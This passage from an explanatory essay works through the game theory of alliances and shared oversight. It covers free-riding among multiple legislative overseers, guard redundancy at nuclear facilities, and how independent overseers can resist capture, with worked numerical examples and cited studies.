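A fourth member with a strength of 2 makes punishment possible. If A stays out, the other three can still save C, with a strength of 6 against 5. They can then expel A and continue to protect one another. A does better to fight if it thinks expulsion would bring more than a 40 per cent chance of losing 10 to a later attack. But C no longer needs A's help in the larger pact, so A has more reason to free-ride.

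Expulsion also fails as a threat if the others can't let the dominant actor take A. If the dominant actor conquered A and used its strength, its total strength would be 7 against the remaining members' 6. They would have to defend A whatever it had done, and A would know this. A milder penalty, such as the loss of trade privileges, may be more believable because it does not help the dominant actor.

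### Should several bodies share an oversight duty?

A legislature that wants to restrain a powerful agency can give the job to one overseer or to several. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, analyses two legislative overseers who want the same thing from an agency that knows better than they do what its project should cost. Either overseer can pay for an audit, and both learn the result.

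Suppose that an audit always reveals the true cost, and that knowing this cost is worth 10 to each of two overseers. If an audit costs 12, neither will pay for it, although it is worth 20 to them jointly. A single overseer who valued it at 20 would order it.

When audits can fail, a second one has some value, but each of two overseers may leave it to the other. Suppose learning the truth is worth 10 to each overseer, and each audit costs 2 and succeeds 70 per cent of the time, independently of the other. A second audit adds 21 percentage points to the chance of learning the truth, which is worth 2.1 to the overseer that orders it. Both therefore order audits, and at least one audit succeeds 91 per cent of the time. If a better method raises each audit's success rate to 75 per cent, a second audit is worth only about 1.9, less than it costs. One overseer then stops auditing, and the chance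 of learning the truth falls to 75 per cent. Gailmard shows that more effective audits can leave the overseers worse off for this reason. An overseer that also gains publicity from its own audits is less likely to stop.

Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, surveyed US federal executives about 2007 and 2008, when Democrats controlled Congress and the president was a Republican. More than 2,200 executives from 128 agencies and bureaus replied. The executives estimated how many congressional committees actively oversaw their agency, and rated how much influence the committees and the White House had over its policies.

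Executives rated the White House as more influential relative to the committees where more committees were involved. The difference between an agency with no active committees and one with nine or more equaled a drop in the committees' influence from "a good bit" to "some" while the White House's stayed the same. Within the same agency, executives who dealt with more committees also reported relatively more White House influence, but the effect was smaller.

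Free-riding is only one possible explanation. More committees also need more time to agree, and they may want different things. Clinton and colleagues could compare the political positions of 30 agencies with those of their overseeing committees, and 25 agencies had at least one committee to their left and another to their right. The survey cannot show how much each problem contributed. It also covers a single Congress and relies on executives' perceptions. However, the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the number of policy areas an agency handled and the agency's importance to the president's agenda.

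Consolidating oversight is difficult because individual members of Congress benefit from sitting on a committee that influences an agency. The 9/11 Commission urged Congress to create one main oversight committee for homeland security in each chamber. Instead, 108 committees and subcommittees came to oversee the Department of Homeland Security.

Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that having too many overseers encourages them to neglect their duties and lets intelligence agencies turn to whichever overseer is most likely to give them what they want.

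### Can more guards mean less security?

After the 2001 attacks, the United States began to deploy more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gives three reasons why more guards might reduce security. Guards may shirk because they rely on their colleagues. A new guard may be working with the attackers and cause the whole system to fail. And people who feel better protected may take more risks. A computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of these hypotheses, but it could not show how strong the effects are at real facilities.

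*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows how much the effect of adding guards depends on the strength of shirking. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compares this with cases where each addition lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 or 5 per cent of its previous level. The table gives the effectiveness of the whole force, which is the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

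| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15 per cent per added guard | Each loses 5 per cent per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.85 | above 0.99 |

In Sagan's version, two guards are best and six are useless. Bunn considers a proportional loss more plausible, since many facilities worldwide employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think a handful of guards is the limit. He acknowledges that there are no public data on the true relationship. Mock attacks could provide some, though guards who know they are being tested are less likely to shirk.

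More guards may also make each one more effective. Some guards at US nuclear plants expected to be so badly outgunned by terrorists that they would probably run away. Bunn suggests that they would be more likely to stand and fight in a force large enough to win. Their problem was a coordination failure, which more partners can fix, rather than free-riding. A larger force can also assign two people to every critical task, so that a single traitor cannot cause a disaster.

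### When duplication helps

Two overseers are most useful when they fail for unrelated reasons. If each independently misses a violation 20 per cent of the time, both miss it only 4 per cent of the time. Even if relying on each other doubled each one's failure rate to 40 per cent, both would miss it 16 per cent of the time, still less often than one careful overseer would. Shared weaknesses remove much of this advantage. If half of each overseer's original 20 per cent failure rate comes from a common cause, such as the same falsified records, both miss the violation about 11 per cent of the time. Clinton and colleagues report that researchers who favour overlapping committees expect them to detect more wrongdoing if they are independent and don't work at cross-purposes.

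A second overseer can also protect against capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the body it is supposed to restrain, but only if each overseer can act alone. Suppose the dominant actor has a 30 per cent chance of capturing each overseer, independently of the other. If either overseer can act alone, the dominant actor must capture both to be safe, and the chance of that is 9 per cent. If the overseers can act only together, capturing one is enough, so adding the second raises the risk from 30 to 51 per cent.

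Overseers that can act alone may still leave the work to each other, as in Gailmard's model. Requiring each to publish its own findings by a fixed date would at least expose the ones that had done nothing.
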